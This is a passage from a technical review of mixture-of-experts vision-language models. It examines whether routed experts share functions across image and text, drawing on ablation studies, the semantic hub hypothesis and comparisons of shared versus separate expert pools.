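| Qwen3-VL | 424 dual-use | −1.7 | −34.8 | −22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 737 with an even share or more of both | −1.2 | −12.8 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | All routed experts | −3.0 | −45.0 | −72.5 |
| Kimi-VL | 159 dual-use | −1.3 | −1.3 | −3.0 |
| Kimi-VL | 197 with an even share or more of both | +0.3 | −4.8 | −3.5 |
| Kimi-VL | All routed experts | −2.0 | −37.2 | −66.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 396 dual-use | −6.2 | −10.2 | −5.5 |
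| Gemma 4 | 468 with an even share or more of both | −7.0 | −10.8 | −4.0 |
| Gemma 4 | All routed experts | −25.5 | −37.0 | −75.0 |

In Qwen3-VL, experts that both modalities use matter for answering questions about images, but not because of what they do to the images. Compensation by other experts can't fully explain this, since removing the output of every routed expert at image positions still lowers the score by only 3 points. Image patches have already passed through a separate vision network before they reach the experts, and attention still works without the experts.

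The amount of text these experts handle doesn't fully explain the damage at text positions. Ge and colleagues also removed the 16 experts per layer that text uses most, 768 in all. By definition, these handle at least as much text as the 424 dual-use experts. Yet removing them lowered accuracy on a yes/no test about which objects an image contains only from 92.5% to 90.8%, while removing the dual-use experts lowered it to 54.2%, close to guessing. On two of the other tests, removing the larger group did slightly more harm. The dual-use experts may help text positions use visual information, though they could also do something more basic, such as preparing a yes or no answer.

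Gemma 4 is the best candidate for experts with a shared function, because removing its dual-use experts does harm at both image and text positions. On MMVP, a test built from pairs of images that vision networks easily confuse, accuracy fell by 14.2 points when the experts were removed at image positions and by 15.8 points when they were removed at text positions. Both figures come from questions about images, so they show only that accuracy on one task depends on these experts at both kinds of position. The experts could still contribute to visual perception at one and reasoning at the other. The only test without images covers school science, which is a different ability.

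The controls for Gemma 4 also leave the question open. The dual-use experts receive 60% of its image assignments, so removing them redirects most of the image processing. Removing another group that handled 60% of the image assignments might do as much harm. Ge and colleagues compared the removal of vision-exclusive experts with the removal of random sets of the same size, but they would need to compare the dual-use experts with sets that had a similar workload.

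Reading printed words in images is a good ability to test further, because an expert that helps recognise "exit" on a sign could plausibly also process the typed word. Silencing all routed experts at image positions harmed this ability in every model. Scores on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, fell by 11.7 points in Qwen3-VL, 16.7 in Kimi-VL and 55.0 in Gemma 4. When only the dual-use experts were silenced at image positions, scores did not change in Qwen3-VL and fell by 1.7 points in Kimi-VL and 10 in Gemma 4.

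### Measuring importance separately for images and text

Kim (2026), in *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured how much each expert matters to each modality by a cheaper method. If H(x) is the output of an expert layer for token x, and H₋ⱼ(x) is the output after removing expert j and rescaling the weights of the others, the importance of expert j is

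ΔH_j = average of ‖H(x) − H₋ⱼ(x)‖²

Experts can be ranked by their average importance over text tokens or over image patches. In the layers that Kim cites, the rank correlation between the two rankings was between −0.11 and 0.05, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. An expert's importance to text therefore barely predicts its importance to images.

This is weaker evidence against shared functions than it looks, because an expert's importance to images depends heavily on which images are used. When Kim compared two collections of images, ShareGPT4V and ChartNet, the correlation between their image rankings was about 0, while the text rankings had a correlation of about 0.5. A difference between the image and text rankings therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a difference between the modalities.

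The measure also covers only the immediate change in a layer's output. Kim compared it with the change in the model's predictions and found rank correlations above 0.8 in deep layers but weaker ones in shallow layers. Removing an expert shifted the predictions up to 29 times more at image positions than at text positions. Predictions at image positions aren't part of the answer when a model writes only text, so a large shift there is consistent with the small accuracy losses that Ge and colleagues measured in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL.

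Shared experts are always on and serve both modalities, so they might do work common to both. *FastMMoE* (2025) describes a test on DeepSeek-VL2, which has two shared experts. Reducing the routed experts per image token from six to three left the average score almost unchanged (72.83 against 72.77), as long as both shared experts stayed active. Cutting the shared experts as well caused a large drop, particularly in reading text in images. *FastMMoE* attributes the drop to the loss of knowledge that doesn't depend on modality. But the experiment reduced experts only for image tokens, so it doesn't show whether text needs the shared experts for the same purpose.

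### How meaning can be shared without shared experts

Two experts that never process the same tokens can still contribute to a shared representation, because all tokens share attention and the residual connections. Suppose one expert receives image patches of a dog, another receives the word "dog", and both add the same vector d to their tokens. Later layers can use d in the same way for either token. The model then has a shared representation of dogs, even though no expert has processed both the patches and the word. Attention could also make the patch and word vectors more similar, even without the experts.

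Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that models place inputs with similar meanings close together in their middle layers, whatever the language or modality. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience about a region of the brain that combines information from the different senses. For a caption c that belongs to image v and an unrelated caption u, the hypothesis predicts that

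similarity(v, c) > similarity(v, u)

In a test with 1,000 images and captions, LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B both represented an image and its own caption more similarly than an image and a non-matching caption. Neither model has routed experts, and neither was explicitly trained to produce this similarity, unlike LIMoE, which uses contrastive training.

In another test, Wu and colleagues gave LLaVA images of a single colour and compared each patch vector with the vectors the model uses to choose its output words. In some middle layers, the closest word in the whole vocabulary was the name of the colour more than 20% of the time. This is far above chance, but most patches were still closest to some other word.

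Wu and colleagues then checked whether the model uses these representations. They showed Chameleon an image with two colours and replaced the patch vectors of one colour with a vector for the name of a third. The intervention counted as a success if the model, when asked which colours it saw, named both the new colour and the untouched one. At the best layer, it did so in over 80% of 48 cases. The untouched colour served as a control, because a vector that simply pushed the model to name the new colour could have affected both answers. They found a similar effect in SALMONN, a model for audio and text, where moving the representation of an animal's call towards the name of another animal shifted the model's answer to whether the animal was a mammal.

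The colour experiment is more direct evidence for shared meaning outside the experts than the similarity scores are. The researchers replaced the patch vectors at the chosen layer and every later one, so nothing the later feed-forward layers computed at those positions could affect the answer. Other positions could read the inserted vectors only through attention. A model can therefore use a word's vector in place of an image's without further processing at the image positions. However, the test covered only four simple colours, and Chameleon failed harder questions about them even without the intervention.

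*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) also points to attention as the main route from image to text. In deeper layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model's prediction depended less on information available only from the image and more on information in the language positions. To test this causally, the researchers blocked attention between the image and the question in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted that visual information would stay at the image positions. This would fit the results for Qwen3-VL, where the experts do their important work after the text positions have received information from the image.

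Different components can also do the same work for the two modalities. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that could account for most of a model's performance on the image version of a task, and did the same for the text version. On average, the two sets shared only 18% of their components. The researchers then exchanged parts of the two sets.

| Positions | Overlap, corrected for chance | Effect of exchanging the parts |
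|---|---|---|
| Image or text that contains the data | Close to 0% | No better than random components |
| Question | 12% | Little loss |
| Answer | 38% | Little loss |

At the question and answer positions, the two modalities used mostly different components, but these did similar enough work to be swapped. At the data positions, where the model processes the picture or the list itself, the components were not interchangeable. If routed experts behave the same way, low overlap between the experts each modality uses would not rule out a shared function. Experts would also be more likely to share work across tasks at the question and answer positions than at the image and caption positions.

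Shared routing could be a result of shared meaning. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick showed that tokens with similar vectors tend to go to the same experts because routers are linear. If images and captions become more alike in the middle layers for any reason, they will tend to share more experts there. The overlap in deeper layers of some models may therefore result from a semantic hub that those experts did not create.

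Later work suggests that where a shared representation affects behaviour depends on the model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports the effects of changing a direction in the vectors that relates to vision and language. In nine of the ten multimodal set-ups, the change harmed written tasks that involve spatial imagery, but harmed symbol-manipulation tasks less or not at all. So a representation linked to vision can matter even when there is no image. The most influential layers were 3 to 8 in Qwen3-VL, but 21 to 28 in BAGEL and Janus-Pro, so evidently not every model has a hub in its middle layers. In Qwen3-VL, the influential layers come before the middle ones where *Seeing but Not Thinking* found few visual experts.

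A model can also represent a concept without reliably reasoning with it. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes interventions that replaced the representation of one concept with another in vision-language models. The stronger method changed nearly every answer to direct questions about the concept, but its success varied much more when the answer required one further step. For example, a model might identify an animal as a penguin after the intervention but not reliably conclude that it lives in the south. This resembles the failures that Xu and colleagues describe and suggests another explanation for them: the model recognises the content but doesn't use it in the next step.

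### A test with paired images and captions

A direct test would give a model the same information as an image and as a caption, then ask the same question about both. For example, the image could show three dogs and two cats, the caption could list them, and the question could be "How many dogs are there?" The test should cover several abilities, such as naming, counting, judging positions and reading, with several subjects for each. Researchers should keep only questions that the intact model answers correctly in both formats. If it already fails a question in one format, disabling an expert may cause a loss only in the other.

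The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. Use half of the pairs to choose candidate experts. Each should have a text share between 40 and 60% and receive at least an even share of both image and text tokens, leaving out padding and blank areas.
2. For each candidate, use the same half to record which concepts and abilities increase its use in both formats, and group the candidates accordingly.
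3. On the other half, remove one group at a time, but only at the positions of the image or caption. The question and answer consist of text in both versions, so removing experts there would produce similar losses even if they did nothing for images.
4. Remove control experts that have the same workload. If the candidates receive 10% of the image assignments in a layer, the controls for the image version should receive 10% too. The caption version needs its own controls, matched on text assignments.
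5. Repeat the removals with re-routing and with zeroing, to see how far other experts can take over.

For an ability a and a modality m, the useful quantity is the harm beyond that of the controls:

X(a, m) = loss without the candidates − loss without the controls

Suppose removing a group of candidate experts lowers counting accuracy by 9 points with images and 8 with captions, while removing the controls lowers it by 2 points in each format. The excess harm is then 7 points with images and 6 with captions. If the excess harm to naming and reading is close to zero in both formats, the model needs these experts specifically for counting in both. If accuracy falls equally on every ability, the experts are important to both modalities but may do something very general, such as keeping the vectors at a normal size.

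The different views predict different results.

| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Language experts divide by word and grammar | With captions, the harm depends on the types of word in them. Images show no matching pattern. |
| Vision experts divide by subject | With images, the harm depends on the subject, such as animals or vehicles, more than on the ability. Captions on the same subject need not suffer. |
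| Images and text claim separate experts | Few experts qualify as candidates, and removing them does no more harm than removing the controls. |
| Some experts serve every modality | The same ability suffers in both formats, by clearly more than with the controls. |
| Shared meaning sits mainly outside the experts | Matching images and captions remain similar after the removal, and the candidates do no more harm than the controls. Blocking attention does much more. |

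Even if the same ability suffers in both formats, an expert might contribute to it differently in each. Researchers could check this by applying the comparison from the semantic hub experiments to the expert's outputs. An expert that does the same work for dogs in both modalities should produce more similar outputs for a dog patch and the word "dog" than for a dog patch and the word "car". This gap in similarity should be larger in the expert's outputs than in its inputs, because otherwise the expert may only be passing on a similarity that already existed.

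The test would need more questions than most ablation studies use. Ge and colleagues used 120 from each of their five main sources. If a removal changes whether one answer in ten is correct, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 2.9 points with 120 questions and 1 point with 1,000. The choice of model also matters, because silencing every routed expert at image positions in Qwen3-VL lowers accuracy so little that a shared function would be hard to detect outside reading tasks. It should be much easier to detect in Gemma 4, which loses 25.5 points.

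## Whether shared or separate experts make better models

Some designers fix in advance which experts images, speech and text may use. Combining separate experts with shared ones has improved models whose experts began as copies of one ordinary network. In two models that already had many trained experts, restricting each modality to a fixed pool lowered scores, especially on text, while milder guidance raised them. Much of the difference between these results may come from how many trained experts text can still use. A better score shows only that a constraint helped training, not that a freely routed model would divide its experts the same way or that a shared expert does the same work for different modalities.

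### MoIIE: separate pools and a common pool

*MoIIE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives images and text separate routers. In the standard version, each expert layer has one image expert, one text expert and two common experts. Each router picks the best two from its own modality's expert and the two common ones.

Each token has only one separate expert to choose from, so it must use at least one common expert. Wang and colleagues describe tokens that use only their own modality's experts, but this is possible only in a larger version with eight experts. They also found that tokens relied more on their own modality's expert in the first half of the network and more on common experts in the second half, which resembles the depth pattern in MoEMB. However, even a random choice would give the common experts two thirds of the assignments.

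The baselines were an ordinary network, a version with free routing and a version with entirely separate pools. All of them started from the same language model, and every expert began as a copy of that model's feed-forward layer. The table gives average scores on 13 image-and-text tests. The column headings show the language model and the number of training examples.

| Design | Phi-3-mini, 2 million | Phi-3-mini, 2.7 million | LLaMA3-8B, 2 million |
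|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 57.1 | 58.8 | 59.4 |
| Free routing | 57.2 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| Separate pools only | 57.4 | 59.1 | 60.0 |
| Separate and common pools | 57.9 | 60.0 | 60.6 |

MoIIE's gains are small but consistent. It beat free routing in 36 of the 39 comparisons and separate pools in 33. The comparisons are not independent, because they come from only three trained models per design.

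All the versions with experts have four per layer. If they also all use k = 2, their parameters and computation match almost exactly. The ordinary network is not matched with MoIIE, because it runs one feed-forward layer where MoIIE runs two experts.

MoIIE's advantage over separate pools could come from giving the router a choice of experts rather than from sharing them. If the version with separate pools has two experts per modality and the router picks two per token (k = 2), every image token uses both image experts, and the router can only adjust their weights. MoIIE gives the router three candidates to choose from for each token.

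The same problem affects a test of the pool sizes. With eight experts in total, a version with four common experts averaged 63.9 on seven tests, compared with 63.5 for a version with two. Each token had six candidate experts in the first version and five in the second. Wang and colleagues say that the balanced version, with four common experts, was consistently better, but it scored higher on three tests, lower on three and the same on one.

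### SMoES: guidance without fixed pools

Bo, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced SMoES in *Soft Modality-Guided Expert Specialization in MoE-VLMs*. Any token can go to any expert, but a training loss encourages groups of experts to specialise according to how much tokens have fused with the other modality.

One way to measure this fusion follows attention. A word starts with a text score of 1 and an image patch with 0. At each layer, the new score is

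M_new = (‖a‖ M_att + ‖x‖ M) / (‖a‖ + ‖x‖)

where M is the token's current score, M_att is the attention-weighted average score of the tokens it attends to, and ‖a‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the attention output and the token's existing vector. Suppose a word gives 40% of its attention to image patches that score 0 and the rest to words that score 1, so M_att is 0.6. If the lengths are 1 and 3, its new score is (0.6 + 3) / 4 = 0.9. Another version estimates the score from how closely a token's vector matches the usual distribution of text or image vectors in that layer.

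SMoES then sorts the experts in each layer into eight groups by how much of their input is text. The extra loss rewards mutual information between a token's score and the group that handles it, so the group should be a good predictor of the score. The load-balancing loss applies only within each group, so some groups can process more tokens than others.

Bo and colleagues added a vision network to four pretrained mixture-of-experts language models and compared SMoES with free routing. The table shows the change from free routing to SMoES with attention-based scores, across ten multimodal and six language-only tests.

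| Language model | Multimodal | Language only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | +1.8% | +6.2% |
| OLMoE | +0.5% | +6.7% |
| Moonlight-MoE | +0.2% | +4.5% |
| Qwen3-MoE | +1.3% | +0.1% |

The relative gains from SMoES average 0.9% on multimodal tests and 4.2% on language-only tests, across the four models and both kinds of score. Parameters, active experts and training data are the same with and without SMoES, so extra capacity can't explain the gains.

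However, the language gains are uneven. In OLMoE, about 70% of the gain comes from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely continuation of a passage, where accuracy rose from 48.3% to 62.2%. Without it, the average gain would be 2.3%. All the models started with language skills that training on images could damage, so SMoES may partly prevent losses rather than add ability. Comparing the scores with those of the original language models would help distinguish between these explanations.

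The ablations suggest that SMoES's gains do not come from stricter separation. In DeepSeekMoE, grouping the experts without the extra loss raised the overall score by 1.7%, about half of the 3.5% gain from the full method. Looser balancing between groups may partly explain this. Replacing the gradual scores with fixed image and text labels increased separation but lowered the overall score to 0.3% below free routing. LIMoE also lost accuracy when its training rewarded strict separation.

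Bo and colleagues measure separation by how far the experts' text shares lie from 50%, on a scale from 0 to 1. In OLMoE, fixed labels and the distribution-based scores produced almost the same separation (0.756 and 0.754), but the overall gain was 0.7% with fixed labels and 2.0% with the scores. The gain evidently depends on which tokens the experts separate, as well as how strongly they separate them.

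### Fixed pools in models with trained experts

Bo and colleagues also tested fixed pools, including layouts based on MoIIE. Both models in the table have 64 routed experts per layer, and all changes are relative to free routing.

| Text, image and common experts | Open to text | DeepSeekMoE, multimodal | DeepSeekMoE, language | OLMoE, multimodal | OLMoE, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 32, 0 | 32 | −3.9% | −26.2% | −6.1% | −34.1% |
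| 24, 24, 16 | 40 | −2.6% | −20.7% | −4.2% | −23.4% |
| 48, 16, 0 | 48 | −1.8% | −14.5% | −2.0% | −16.2% |
| 16, 16, 32 | 48 | −1.5% | −13.1% | −3.0% | −14.7% |
| 32, 16, 16 | 48 | −1.9% | −9.6% | −1.8% | −18.7% |

Every hand-made division of the experts did worse than free routing. Bo and colleagues conclude that such divisions don't fit the experts' actual capacity or the way data vary between layers, and they suggest that this is why mainstream models don't use explicit control over modality.

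The table suggests a simpler cause. These models learned language with all 64 experts available, so closing half of them removes trained capacity they had been using for text. In both models, the losses shrink as more experts stay open to text. This holds even for the multimodal tests, where 16 image experts and 48 text experts did better than 32 of each.

The last three rows all have 48 experts open to text, but the common pool ranges from none to 32. A common pool brings no consistent benefit here. With 16 common experts, for example, the language loss was smaller than with none in DeepSeekMoE but larger in OLMoE. The comparison is imperfect because the number of experts open to images also varies, but it gives little support to the idea that common experts are valuable in themselves.

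The average language losses need to be interpreted with some caution, because averaging relative changes gives a lot of weight to tests with low scores. In DeepSeekMoE with 32 text experts, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 10.5% to 2.5%, which accounts for about half of the 26.2% average loss. But accuracy on the MMLU exam questions also fell, from 46.2% to 37.4%, so the loss was not limited to GSM8K.

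### MoST: speech, text and an always-on expert

MoST starts from DeepSeek-V2 Lite, a pretrained mixture-of-experts language model, and reserves half of the 64 routed experts in each layer for speech. The router calculates softmax weights for all the experts, then sets the weights of the other modality's experts to zero and picks the top k from the rest. If two text experts have weights of 0.4 and 0.1 and two speech experts have 0.3 and 0.2, a text token with k = 2 uses the two text experts. Without the restriction, it would use the experts with weights of 0.4 and 0.3. The layer then adds the output of a shared expert that processes every token.

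*MoST* reports two sets of comparisons. One compares two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, an ordinary language model, converted to use either free routing or MoST's design. MoST's design did better on every measure, with gains (apparently relative to free routing) from 7.3% in speech recognition to 21.8% in spoken question answering. But the design adds both separate pools and a shared expert, so this test can't show which of them helped. If the freely routed version had no shared expert, it also had fewer parameters and used less computation per token.

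The other comparison changes one part of the design at a time. Each version trained for 10,000 steps on speech and text instructions.

- With free routing instead of separate pools, results were worse in speech recognition, speech generation, audio language modelling and spoken question answering.
- Without the shared expert, results were also worse across these tasks.

The paper plots these results without exact scores. All versions had the same number of routed experts, so the version without pools is a fairly well-matched test of separation, provided it kept the shared expert. Removing the shared expert is a less well-matched test because it also reduces capacity. If that expert came from the pretrained model, removing it also discards trained weights, and performance would probably drop even if the expert did nothing to connect speech and text. In ViMoE, an always-on expert made training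 more stable even though the model handled only images and had no modalities to connect.

MoST's developers did not compare one always-on expert shared by all modalities with a separate one for each. *Beyond Language Modeling* reports this comparison for images and text, and the separate experts performed better. The version with separate experts probably has more parameters, but its better performance is still a reason to doubt that the always-on expert has to be shared.

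### When each side appears to be right

Dividing DeepSeekMoE's experts into 32 for text and 32 for images gives almost the same design as MoST, since DeepSeekMoE also has two always-on shared experts. Yet this division did worse than free routing with images, while MoST's separate pools did better than free routing with speech. There are at least three possible reasons. MoST's ablations tested only speech tasks, so they don't show how much text performance suffered. They also used about 2.6 million training examples, compared with 665,000 in the final stage of Bo and colleagues' training, which gave the experts more time to adapt. And MoST has to generate speech as well as understand it, so it may benefit more from experts reserved for sound.

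*MoST* justifies dividing the experts by index number by arguing that experts have no specialities before training. That is true of random weights, but MoST starts from a trained language model. Antoine and colleagues found that the experts of a related model, DeepSeek-MoE, already received different parts of speech. An arbitrary split can therefore stop text from reaching experts it relied on. The full MoST model still scores 55.4% on MMLU after much longer training, but without a freely routed version trained in the same way, we can't tell how much the split reduced its language ability.

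Starting from copies of an ordinary network avoids this problem. In MoIIE, every expert starts as a copy of the original feed-forward layer, so text keeps what that layer had learned whichever experts it can use. A router that can choose any expert also has little basis for choosing between identical copies, while fixed pools make the copies diverge by giving them different data. Pools may therefore help most when there are few experts and they all start out the same. However, Wang and colleagues tested only multimodal tasks, so they could have missed a decline in language performance.

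When a model learns from images and text from the start, neither shared nor separate experts have a clear advantage. LIMoE did equally well with both. Mustafa Shukor and his co-authors found that free routing did better, but this may be due to its greater capacity.

Added capacity may also explain a positive result for separate experts in medicine. *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision-Language Learning* (2026) reports that modality experts improved 15 of 18 test results, with the same data, training settings and random seed. According to the paper, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of routing from that of the added parameters, or show that the advantage would last through longer training.

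Separating experts can also make a model faster to run, whatever the effect on accuracy. Bo and colleagues split OLMoE's experts between two processors, keeping experts with similar modality preferences together. On one set of questions, the share of image tokens that needed an expert on the other processor fell from 97.7% to 15.0%. The model began its answers 9 to 22% sooner across the two sets tested. The share hardly changed for text tokens in the prompt (99.5% to 99.3%), so in this test the gain while reading the prompt came almost entirely from images.
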